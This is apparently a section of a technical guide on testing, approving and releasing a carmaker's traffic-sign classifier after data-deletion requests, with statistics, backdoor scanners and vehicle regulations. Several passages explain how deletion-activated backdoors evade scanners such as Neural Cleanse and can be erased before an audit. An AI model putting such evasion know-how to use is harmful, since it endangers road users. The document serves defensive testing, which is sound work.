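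Researchers often use membership inference to check whether a model has forgotten deleted data, but *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection* notes that these tests provide no formal guarantee. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, also lists work on provably secure unlearning. Even a flawless proof could show only that the company trained the model without the deleted records, so a model with planted images still in its training set would pass.

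A carmaker that uses full retraining can offer a simpler check by giving an independent auditor the training manifest, the remaining data and the training program, with the random numbers fixed. The auditor confirms that the deleted record numbers are absent, repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with those in the released model. The auditor needs hardware that reproduces the calculations exactly, and must also check for copies of the deleted records under other record numbers.

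## Test the updated model before release

Whichever method removes the data, the company has to test the updated model as a new one, preferably starting with the cheapest tests:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each sign type | Damage to a whole class | Faults on a few signs, or only on marked signs |
| Image-by-image comparison with the old model | Signs that only the new model misreads | Signs outside the test set |
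| Robustness tests | Weaker reading of dirty, dark or altered signs | Alterations that nobody tried |
| Backdoor scan | Active backdoors, especially those with small triggers | Suppressed backdoors and faults on a single picture |
| Closed-course driving | Late or unstable readings in the complete vehicle | Rare errors |

### Count errors for each sign type

If the updated model misread all 270 stop-sign images in the GTSRB test set, its overall accuracy would fall by only 2.1 percentage points, so the tester needs a separate result for each sign type.

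Even a perfect score on 270 images leaves room for errors. If a classifier misreads a share p of stop signs, its chance of reading n independent images correctly is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Independent stop signs, all read correctly | Highest plausible error rate |
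|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 270 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error raises the number needed to support a limit of 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

The 270 stop images are not independent, because they show only nine physical signs. If the classifier tends to get all the images of a sign right or all of them wrong, the first row of the table applies and the true error rate could be as high as 28%. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore between 1.1% and 28%. GTSRB doesn't help narrow this range, because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the test images and left out which ones show the same sign. A carmaker should store an ID for the physical sign with every image in its own test set, and count signs as well as images.

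The test set provides much more evidence about how often the classifier mistakes other signs for stop signs, because it has 12,360 images of other sign types, taken from 412 physical signs. If the classifier reads none of them as "stop", the highest plausible rate of this error is 0.02% counted by image, or 0.7% counted by sign.

All these limits apply only to signs like the ones in the test set. If no test sign has a yellow square on it, a classifier can read every test sign correctly and still misread every stop sign that has the square. Testing it on another 10,000 images without the square wouldn't reveal the error.

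Engineers can also weight errors by how dangerous they are. Suppose they give a weight of 10 to a stop sign read as "speed limit 80" and a weight of 1 to a stop sign read as "no entry". An old model that misreads four stop images as "no entry" scores 4. A new model that misreads two as "speed limit 80" scores 20, although it makes half as many errors. Enough reductions in minor errors could still offset a dangerous error in the weighted total, so the most dangerous confusions should have their own limits.

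### Compare the old and new models image by image

A negative flip is an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = images that only the old model gets right ÷ all test images

Suppose the old model misreads 126 GTSRB test images. The new one corrects 46 of those errors but makes 36 new ones, so it misreads 116. Accuracy rises from 99.00% to 99.08%, and the negative flip rate is 0.29%. But if 30 of the 36 new errors are all 30 images of one stop sign, the new model fails to recognize a sign that the old model always recognized.

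Retraining causes flips even without deletions. Yan and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images. A sign classifier with a low error rate would have far fewer negative flips, since the negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate.

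Engineers can train several control models on the original data with different starting weights to separate the effect of a deletion from randomness in training. If the controls typically misclassify two or three stop-sign images that the original model got right, and the updated model misclassifies 30 such images, the deletion is the likely cause.

It also helps to compare how many signs only the old model gets right with how many only the new model gets right. Suppose the models disagree about 14 physical stop signs, and the old model is right about 12 of them and the new model about the other 2. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this bad would be about 0.6%. Chance is then a poor explanation, and engineers should examine the data the company deleted.

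Reviewers should test more than the images that were difficult for the old model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in extreme cases, negative flips (images the old model classified correctly but the updated model gets wrong) also occur far from any decision boundary, where the model's confidence is high.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips, in which the new model misclassifies images that the old one got right, by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on those images that the old model classified correctly. In one ImageNet experiment, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, with almost no change in the overall error rate. After a deletion request, however, a new model trained this way can inherit the influence of the deleted records, because the old model learned from them. The company could then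 no longer claim exact unlearning.

Deletion requests can also weaken the test. If the test set includes customers' images, an attacker who knows this could have the ones most likely to reveal a fault removed, and an honest customer could do the same by accident. It is safer to build the main test set from images of signs that the company's own test cars recorded and that contain no personal data.

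### Repeat the robustness tests

A model can stay accurate on clear pictures while getting worse at reading difficult ones. The tester should rerun every test on pictures with rain, darkness, dirt and partly hidden signs, and again report the results for each sign type.

*Synset Signset Germany* provides additional test images, with 500 synthetic images of each sign type. Its first 43 types match those in GTSRB. A classifier trained on GTSRB scored 99.9% on GTSRB's test images but only 89.4% and 87.4% on two synthetic sets made with different rendering software. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between real and synthetic images, so these scores don't estimate accuracy on the road. They are more useful for comparing two versions of a model, because both are tested on the same images and score far enough below 100% for a difference to show.

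Deliberately altered pictures need the same image-by-image comparison as ordinary ones. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that some alterations that fail against an old model succeed against its replacement, even when the replacement resists alterations better on average. A tester should keep the altered stop signs that the old model read correctly and try them on the new one. The tester also needs to prepare alterations for the new model, since the old ones target the old model's weaknesses.

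Another easy test is to paste a collection of simple marks, such as white squares and coloured stickers, onto every stop-sign image. This would reveal a backdoor whose trigger is in the collection. The company needs a scanner to find backdoors with other triggers.

### How Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor

A backdoor scanner checks a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this by measuring how much of an image must change for the model to misread it. Making a model read an ordinary sign as "speed limit 80" usually requires changing much of the picture, but a few pixels are enough if the model has a backdoor.

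For each sign type t, the program searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify pictures of other signs as t. It places the pattern on a picture x like this:

altered picture = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

It then adjusts m and Δ to make the following total as small as possible:

loss of the altered pictures with label t + λ × |m|

- Δ is the pattern, with a colour for every pixel.
- m is the mask, with a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it.
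- |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers.
- λ controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. The program adjusts it so that the pattern fools the model on more than 99% of the pictures.

On GTSRB this produces 43 patterns, one per sign type. The program then checks whether any is unusually small. It finds the median size, and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the 43 sizes from that middle value. Each sign type gets an anomaly index:

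anomaly index = (median size − size for this sign type) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. An index above 2 marks the sign type as a likely backdoor target.

Suppose the median pattern covers 64 pixels and the MAD is 9. The denominator is then 13.3. If the pattern for "speed limit 80" covers only 16 pixels, its index is 48 ÷ 13.3, or 3.6, and the scanner flags it. A pattern of 49 pixels would have an index of 1.1 and pass. With these values, the scanner flags only patterns smaller than about 37 pixels.

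Wang and colleagues tested six models with active backdoors, including one trained on GTSRB that misread 97.4% of marked signs. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were below 2. The pattern that the program recovered from the GTSRB model was in the same corner of the picture as the real trigger, a white square, and was nearly the same size (14.7 pixels compared with 16).

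### Why scanners pass a suppressed backdoor

While the cover data are in the training set, the trigger seldom works, so there is no shortcut to find. A pattern that makes the model misclassify more than 99% of pictures therefore has to be larger, like the patterns for ordinary sign types.

Zhang and colleagues scanned their GTSRB model before any deletion, and its target class had an average anomaly index of 1.150, far below the threshold of 2. The average across all their datasets and SISA layouts was 1.062. They also tested Randomized Channel Shuffling, which rearranges a network's internal filters and measures how much its responses shift. Its AUROC was 0.613 for the single GTSRB model, but its average was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing.

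Alam and colleagues found that three detectors failed as they added cover images to the GTSRB training set:

| Detector | Flags a backdoor at | Few cover images | More cover images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2 or more | 2.63 | 1.19 |
| STRIP | above 0 | 0.023 | −0.023 |
| Beatrix | 7.38 or more | 9.37 | 5.75 |

"Few" means one cover image for each planted image, and "more" means three for STRIP and four for the others. STRIP alters a marked picture and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Beatrix checks for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity.

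These results also suggest that a scan could detect the backdoor after a deletion. If an attacker supplies four cover images per planted image and then has three quarters of the cover images deleted, exact unlearning produces a model trained with one cover image per planted image. The Neural Cleanse index should then rise from about 1.19 to about 2.63, so a scan that passed the original model would flag the updated one. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect existing scanners to work once the backdoor is active, but they report scans only of the model before deletion.

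An attacker might still evade this test by stopping the deletion requests before the backdoor becomes strong enough to detect. In Alam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with one cover image per planted image, the trigger worked 63.4% of the time, but the Neural Cleanse index was 2.12, just above the detection threshold. A slightly weaker backdoor might stay below the threshold and still cause a car to misread a sign bearing the trigger on many approaches.

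### Scan after every deletion

A clean scan of the original model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor after a deletion, so the company has to scan each updated model. The total computing time depends mainly on how often the company updates the model. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full Neural Cleanse scan of a GTSRB model takes about 73 minutes. The search starts from a random pattern, so Zhang and colleagues ran it five times per model, which would take about six hours. That is easily manageable for a monthly release. But if a company updated its model separately for each of the 600 cover images in Zhang and colleagues' main attack, even one run per update would take about 30 days of computing.

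SISA multiplies the work because each sub-model needs its own scan. Scanning 20 sub-models once would take about 24 hours on the same hardware, though the company could skip any that hadn't changed.

Yu and colleagues also compared scanners on 720 GTSRB models with backdoors and 78 without:

| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 54.2% | 12.8% | 73 minutes |
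| FreeEagle | 46.1% | 10.3% | 5 minutes |
| BARBIE | 86.7% | 61.5% | 60 minutes |
| DFBScanner | 99.0% | 0% | 1 millisecond |

Neural Cleanse did well against small patches like the white square, but poorly against triggers that faintly cover the whole picture or warp it slightly. Its false alarms would also be a nuisance, because a company that scanned 12 clean releases a year would have about an 81% chance of at least one, if the results were independent.

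DFBScanner, Yu and colleagues' own method, inspects a network's last layer instead of searching for a trigger. That layer computes each class's score from a set of weights and a constant. A backdoor has to raise the target class's score whenever the trigger is present, which tends to leave unusual values in that class's weights or constant. DFBScanner calculates up to 62 measures of these irregularities and compares them with the same measures from clean models.

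These are by far the best results in the comparison, but they don't show how well the method would work on a carmaker's model. Yu and colleagues tuned it for each combination of architecture and dataset, using models they knew to be clean or backdoored, so a carmaker would have to train its own clean and backdoored models. Most of the backdoors in the test were also fully active, with success rates above 90%. The attackers had altered 10% of the training data, whereas the planted images in Zhang and colleagues' main attack made up less than 1%. A suppressed backdoor needs a much smaller change in the last layer and could be harder to find.

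Yu and colleagues also had some success without reference models, by looking for outliers in a collection of mostly clean models. With three backdoored models per architecture, they caught 17 of the 18 on GTSRB and flagged none of the 150 clean ones. A carmaker couldn't simply use its own past releases as the collection, because if all of them learned from the same planted images, the faulty model might not stand out.

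Neural Cleanse can miss faults that affect only some signs, because it searches for a pattern that makes the model mistake every other type of sign for one target type. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can restrict a trigger to certain classes. A carmaker worried about stop signs should therefore repeat the search using only stop images, once for each of the other 42 labels. Neither search would find Zhang and colleagues' attack on a single picture, which has no trigger that works on other pictures.

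The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on backdoor detection, gives a similarly mixed assessment. Methods that reconstruct the trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds. In two rounds with object detectors, one team reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93, which is encouraging for systems that find and classify signs in one step. But these methods can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the picture.

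A deletion can also remove the evidence of an attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that works until the attacker has a small part of the marked images deleted. All the images have correct labels, so the request looks harmless. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the deletion removed the backdoor or greatly weakened it. An attacker could use such a backdoor for months and then erase it just before an audit. The company should scan every version for backdoors at release and, where privacy law allows, keep a copy of each so that investigators can examine it later with better tools.

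### Drive the complete vehicle on a closed course

Closed-course tests can show when the vehicle recognizes a sign and what it does next, which image tests can't. Engineers can drive a vehicle past the same stop signs with the old and new software and record how far away each version first reads the sign correctly. If the new version first reads a sign at 25 metres instead of 50, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has too little room for a gentle stop, even though both versions read the sign correctly.

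The test course should include signs that gave doubtful results in the image tests. If a scanner recovered a suspicious pattern, engineers can print it, stick it on a real sign and check whether the fault persists across changes in distance, angle and light. They should use a new or relocated sign for some runs so that the car can't rely on its map or a sign it stored earlier.

Driving tests are too slow to measure rare errors. If the car stops correctly on 60 independent approaches, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 approaches without a failure, and each change in weather, speed or sign condition needs its own set.

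### Rehearse deletions before the first release

A cover-data attack succeeds because the company tests a model trained with the cover images and later releases one trained without them. Before releasing the first model, the company could also train and test some of the models that future deletions would produce. This proposal is inferred from how the attacks work, and the experiments described here don't test it.

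The simplest way to rehearse a deletion request is to retrain the model without one large contributor's data. This shows how much the model depends on that data, so the company can collect replacement images before anyone asks for a deletion.

But this rehearsal wouldn't expose a backdoor if the attacker used only one account, because it removes the planted images along with the cover images. In the trigger attacks tested on GTSRB, planted images have the label the attacker wants the model to give, while nearly all cover images have other labels. Engineers can therefore keep a contributor's images with one label, such as "speed limit 80", and remove the rest. If the contributor planted images with that label, the backdoor becomes active in the rehearsal.

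Repeating this for 43 sign types and 40 large contributors would take 1,720 training runs. At two hours per run, eight graphics processors would need about 18 days. Checking only the ten labels that would be most dangerous on a stop sign would take about four days.

Handling all contributors together would take less computation. For each sign type, the company would train one model on its own images plus the contributors' images of that type only. This takes 43 runs, or about 11 hours on eight processors. It would also work if the attacker had spread the planted and cover images across accounts that the company never linked. The company would need enough images of its own for every sign type, or the rehearsal models would be too inaccurate to test.

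A rehearsal model with an active backdoor would probably pass ordinary accuracy tests, as Zhang and colleagues' results on GTSRB suggest. Each rehearsal model therefore needs a backdoor scan, and the rehearsal will miss any backdoor the scanner can't detect.

Rehearsals also can't cover every possible deletion. They would probably miss attacks that plant no data and only remove ordinary images, or a fault that affects one picture. And they become outdated whenever new images enter the training set.

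### Small losses and lucky passes over many updates

A company that compares each model only with the one before it can accept a large decline in accuracy in small steps. Suppose its rule allows a loss of up to one percentage point per update, and each of 20 updates loses 0.5 points. Every update passes, but accuracy falls by ten points in total. If the company compares every model with the first approved version, the third update exceeds the one-point limit.

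The baseline should include separate figures for stop signs. If each update made the classifier misread one more stop-sign image out of 270, the change would look like noise, but after 20 updates the classifier would misread an additional 7.4% of them.

A backdoor can also grow gradually. Over the ten steps of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attack's success rate rose by 73 percentage points, but never by more than about 19 in one step. A tester who knew the trigger could detect the overall rise by comparing each updated model with the original.

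Repeated testing also gives unsafe models more chances to pass. If each of 100 unsafe updates has a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

The real probability depends on why the tests miss unsafe models. If an unsafe model passes because of bad luck with the test images, each update gives the attacker a new chance, and the probability could be nearly as high. It could be much lower if the tests can't detect one particular kind of attack and the attacker always uses the same kind, because the 100 updates will then either all pass or all fail. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker has chosen a kind the tests can't detect, the probability that at least one update passes is also 5%.

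A hundred unsafe updates is an extreme case, since a company with monthly releases would need more than eight years to make that many. If only one update in 100 were unsafe, the chance of releasing an unsafe model over 100 updates would be about 5%. More commonly, an engineer whose model fails a test might retrain it with different random starting weights and test it again. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is about 40%. The company should record every attempt and find the cause of a failure before allowing a retry.

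The 5% in these examples is an assumption, and a carmaker needs to measure its own figure. Engineers can plant backdoors in copies of the training set, delete the cover images and run the normal release tests on the resulting models. The tests would have to catch 59 out of 59 such models to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the engineers had tried.

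## Approve, release and withdraw model updates under vehicle and AI rules

An updated classifier that passes its tests may still need legal approval before it reaches customers' cars. In the EU and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold, which is called type approval. The authority may have to review that approval if the software later changes. No vehicle rule deals specifically with deletion requests, so engineers must apply general rules on cybersecurity, software updates and automated driving.

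| Rule or standard | Is it binding? | Deletion requests or unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | Yes, in countries that apply it, including the EU | No mention |
| UN Regulation 156 (software updates) | Yes, in countries that apply it, including the EU | No mention |
| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving) | Once in force, in countries that apply it | No mention in published summaries |
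| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 (automated driving) | Only through national law | No mention in published summaries |
| ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Only if a law or contract requires them | Apparently no dedicated procedure |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but mostly indirectly for vehicles | Covers data poisoning, with no mention of unlearning |

### Cybersecurity under Regulation 155

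The UN's vehicle regulations come from its Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but countries outside Europe, such as Japan, also apply them. The EU has required Regulation 155 for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency.

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. It must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type. An annex lists threats to consider, but the manufacturer must also assess any other relevant risk. It therefore can't leave out malicious deletion requests just because the annex doesn't list them.

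The closest listed threat is that someone manipulates the software before an update, while the update process itself stays intact. A cover-data attack fits this description because an outsider has influenced what the model learned, even though the company trains it correctly and delivers it securely. The listed countermeasure is a secure update procedure, which protects the delivery but doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model. If a listed countermeasure isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must add another. An assessor can cite that provision to ask for checks on deletion requests and on each contributor's data.

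After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year. It must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity. An activated backdoor would qualify, but the manufacturer wouldn't know about it. A more practical trigger for notification is a change to the deletion process, such as replacing full retraining with approximate updates.

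### Software updates under Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, defines software as digital data and instructions (UN, 2021). A model's weights are digital data, so sending new weights to a car is a software update even if the code doesn't change.

For an update that follows a deletion, the manufacturer would have to:

1. Find out whether the new model affects any system that needed type approval.
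2. Decide whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle.
3. Assess the effect on other systems that the vehicle needs to operate safely.
4. Record the purpose of the update, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.
5. Notify the approval authority if the update affects the vehicle's technical performance or the approval documents.

The authority can then accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for another test report.

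The second step matters most here because retraining from scratch changes practically every weight, so engineers can't assume that last year's results for sign recognition still hold. But Regulation 156 sets no minimum accuracy for reading signs. A company could confirm that an update passed validation after testing only overall accuracy, so an assessor should ask for the stop-sign results separately.

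Under a draft from a UN working group on AI in vehicles, summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, retraining creates a new system version that engineers must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under Regulation 156. This reading is sensible and would cover deletions, but it isn't binding. The group plans to submit its reference document in June 2027, according to the site.

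### The new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Regulation 185 is for countries that use UN type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States and China, which would have to write it into their own law.

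UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the main duties. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and they must monitor and report how vehicles perform on the road. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

The rules rely more on these duties and on a safety case than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This approach helps with a model that keeps changing, because an assessor can ask the manufacturer to explain how it handles deletions. But an assessor who doesn't know about cover data may accept a weak argument.

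UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but a new UN Regulation normally needs at least six months, so an assessor should check the status of Regulation 185 in each country. Regulation 185 covers only systems that do all the driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance that a driver supervises, and has its own sections on monitoring, software identification and modifications.

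China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new vehicle types with Level 3 or Level 4 automation from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

The UN rules will probably change. GlobalAutoRegs lists thresholds for system updates and end-to-end AI among the items for the next phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

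### Voluntary standards

ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers it a close match for Regulation 155 and names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to Regulation 156. A company can use these standards to organise its evidence, but following them isn't the legal test. Regulation 155 mentions ISO standards only in a footnote, as examples of what an authority's staff should know.

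ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a classifier that can't read signs under snow. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks. If a deletion removes most of the night-time stop signs from the training data, the resulting weakness falls under ISO 21448 when an honest customer made the request and under ISO/SAE 21434 when an attacker did. Engineers often can't tell at first which case they have, so the safety and security teams should review deletions together.

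ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It treats datasets as needing requirements, checks and maintenance throughout their life, and deleting data can be handled as part of that maintenance. UL 4600 is a US standard for judging autonomous products by their safety cases. Neither appears to have a special procedure for unlearning, but both give an assessor a reason to ask how a change in the training data affects the safety argument.

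### How far the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. This clearly covers planted images, but less clearly covers the deletion that activates them, because a customer who uses a legal right to erasure isn't obviously unauthorised. The sensible reading treats the planting and the deletion as parts of one attack.

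Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it during the first assessment. A company might argue that this exception covers regular retraining after deletions, but it seems to have been written for systems that learn in use, so it may not apply.

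Neither article applies directly to an ordinary car, because Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products covered by certain older laws, including vehicle type-approval law, from most of the Act's requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take some of those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, including those under Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which covers automated vehicles.

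The Commission has to consider only the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 15 but not Article 43, which is in Section 5. Future vehicle rules could therefore apply Article 15's duty to resist data poisoning to cars, but they would not automatically include Article 43(4)'s exception for planned changes. A carmaker can't rely on that exception to avoid a new assessment under type-approval law.

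Amendments that postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The earlier date could apply to a road operator whose cameras help control traffic, because the Act lists safety components used to manage road traffic as a stand-alone high-risk use.

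### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale. Those standards include no test for traffic-sign recognition. A carmaker can therefore usually release a retrained sign classifier without asking NHTSA for approval.

US regulators mostly act after release. If a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair them. Waymo's school-bus recall followed this process, and the repair was a software update. States can add their own conditions, such as California's permit requirement for driverless cars.

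NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and safety monitoring after deployment among the guidance's possible chapters. The comment period runs until at least July 2027. Until the United States adopts binding rules, a company's main legal reason to test a model after a deletion is the risk of a recall or a lawsuit.

### Approve a plan for changes in advance

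US medical-device law has a more developed way to handle models that change often. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. It can then make the planned changes without a new application if it follows the approved method. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

FDA guidance divides such a plan into three parts. A carmaker could write one for deletions like this:

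- **The planned changes.** For each release, the company may remove up to 1% of the training images and up to 2% of the images of any sign type, then retrain the same network from scratch.
- **The method.** The plan fixes how engineers select the records, train the model, test it and deliver it, with pass marks for each sign type.
- **The impact assessment.** The company describes the risks of the changes, including the activation of a backdoor, and how the method limits them.

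Size limits help against accidental damage but are weak against attacks. The 600 cover images in Zhang and colleagues' main attack on GTSRB were about 1.7% of the training set, so under the 1% limit the company could not delete them all in one release but could do so over two. Huang, Mao and Zhong needed to delete only 99 cover images, about 0.25%, and the attack on a single picture needed 15. Both deletions would fall within the plan.

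The plan should therefore approve the update process without approving its results in advance. Every retrained model would still have to pass the stop-sign tests and a backdoor scan, and there should be a separate limit on the total data deleted since the first approval. If a review finds suspicious deletion requests, the plan no longer covers the update, which goes to the authority for a full assessment.

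Vehicle law has no equivalent of the FDA's plan for this purpose. Under Regulation 156, the authority can accept that a notified change still complies. An agreed plan might speed up that decision, but the manufacturer would still have to send the notification. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities assess a company's AI management system, including its control of data and model changes, instead of re-approving each model update. This could work well for frequent, honest deletions. But no outside authority would examine the individual model, so safety against cover-data attacks would depend on whether the management system required the right tests.

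### A safety case for one update

Suppose a carmaker trains its classifier on a million images, including 20,000 of stop signs. Over a month, 85 customers ask it to delete 1,200 images, 140 of which show stop signs. The cars have braking assistance that a driver supervises. The company wants to support this claim:

*Removing these 1,200 records has not made stop-sign recognition unsafe on the roads and at the speeds for which the company approved the system.*

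The evidence comes from each step of the work. The details here are invented:

| Step | Evidence for this update |
|---|---|
| Find who can change the model | The training manifest links every deleted record to one of the 85 accounts. |
| Rule out altered copies | The deletion program accepts only record numbers, so no submitted image reached the model. |
| Look for harmful deletions of genuine records | Reviewers examined the accounts' other images. They found conflicting labels in two accounts and left out all the images from both. |
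| Estimate the effect on the vehicle | The hazard rating is ASIL C. The car compares signs with a map, and a driver supervises. |
| Check the requests | No group of related accounts supplied more than 0.5% of the stop-sign images. |
| Remove the data | Engineers retrained the network from scratch, and an auditor reproduced its weights. |
| Test the model | It read 3,000 different physical stop signs correctly, did no worse than the first approved version, passed a backdoor scan and stopped correctly on a closed course. |

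The test result is good, but it can't support the claim alone. With no errors on 3,000 signs, the true error rate could still be about 0.1%. If 100,000 cars each pass two stop signs a day, that is up to 200 misread signs a day. If the map catches 95% of these errors and the driver catches 99% of the rest, the fleet could still miss about one stop every ten days. The company has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable, and it needs evidence for the 95% and 99% figures.

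The hardest objection to answer is that an attacker may have planted images through accounts the company never linked to these 85 customers. The model could then have a working backdoor even if everything in the table is true, because the stop signs in the test set wouldn't carry the trigger and the scanner might miss it.

A clean scan lowers this risk less than it might seem. Suppose one batch of deletions in 1,000 activates a backdoor. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse caught 54.2% of backdoored GTSRB models and wrongly flagged 12.8% of clean ones. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor is:

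(0.001 × 0.458) ÷ (0.001 × 0.458 + 0.999 × 0.872) = 0.00053

That is about one in 1,900, so the scan roughly halves the risk. A better scanner would lower the risk further, but only if it worked as well on the carmaker's model as in published tests.

The company can answer part of the objection without having to detect attacks. If it trains its speed-limit classes only on images from its own test cars, a customer can't plant the images with speed-limit labels that the trigger attacks tested on GTSRB would require. This protects against the classifier mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, as long as an attacker can't tamper with the company's own images. It may also make the classifier worse at reading unusual speed-limit signs.

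The company should refuse to release the model if any of these conditions holds:

- Stop-sign results are worse than those of the first approved version by more than a limit that the company set before testing.
- A scanner flags the model, and engineers can't show that it is a false alarm.
- The company can't trace the source of the remaining images with labels that would be dangerous on a stop sign.
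- There is no safe replacement ready in case the new model fails on the road.

The person who approves a model update shouldn't also be responsible for meeting erasure deadlines. Otherwise, someone who is late with 1,200 deletions has a reason to accept a doubtful test result.

### Sign the file that the engineers tested

Once the company approves a model, it has to make sure that cars install exactly that file. A digital signature does this in three steps:

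1. The release program computes a hash of the model file.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that only the company holds.
3. The car computes the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key. If one weight has changed, the check fails and the car rejects the file.

Signing model updates helps the manufacturer meet its duty under Regulation 156 to protect their authenticity and integrity. It stops an attacker from replacing the model on its way to the car, but it doesn't protect against a malicious deletion, because that fault is already in the model when the manufacturer signs it.

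Along with the model, the company can sign a short release record containing the hashes of the model, the training manifest and the test report, and the deletion batch number. If the release program signs a model only when its hash matches the one in the test report, nobody can retrain the model after the tests and ship the untested version by mistake. Requiring two people to approve each signature also makes it harder for a single employee to tamper with a release.

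These hashes are also useful in later investigations. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to keep information that identifies each software version, including data such as hashes for checking that a file is unchanged. A company can keep an old model's hash after deleting the model, so investigators could still confirm which version a crashed car was running, although they couldn't test that version unless a copy survived.

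### Release the model in stages

In a staged release, a carmaker sends the model to a small part of the fleet first. It might start with its own test cars, then expand to 1% of customers' cars, then 10%, and finally the whole fleet, deciding at each stage whether to continue.

The first stage of a customer release can provide far more evidence than the test set. If it covers 1% of a 100,000-car fleet, and each of those 1,000 cars passes two stop signs a day, they make 28,000 approaches in two weeks. If monitoring would reveal every misread sign and finds none, the highest plausible error rate is about 0.01%, a tenth of the limit from the 3,000 test signs.

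That figure is too optimistic, because people drive the same routes every day. If the 1,000 cars pass only 1,500 different stop signs, and the classifier tends to read each sign always correctly or always wrongly, the limit is about 0.2% of signs. Choosing cars in different regions would add more signs than running the first stage for longer.

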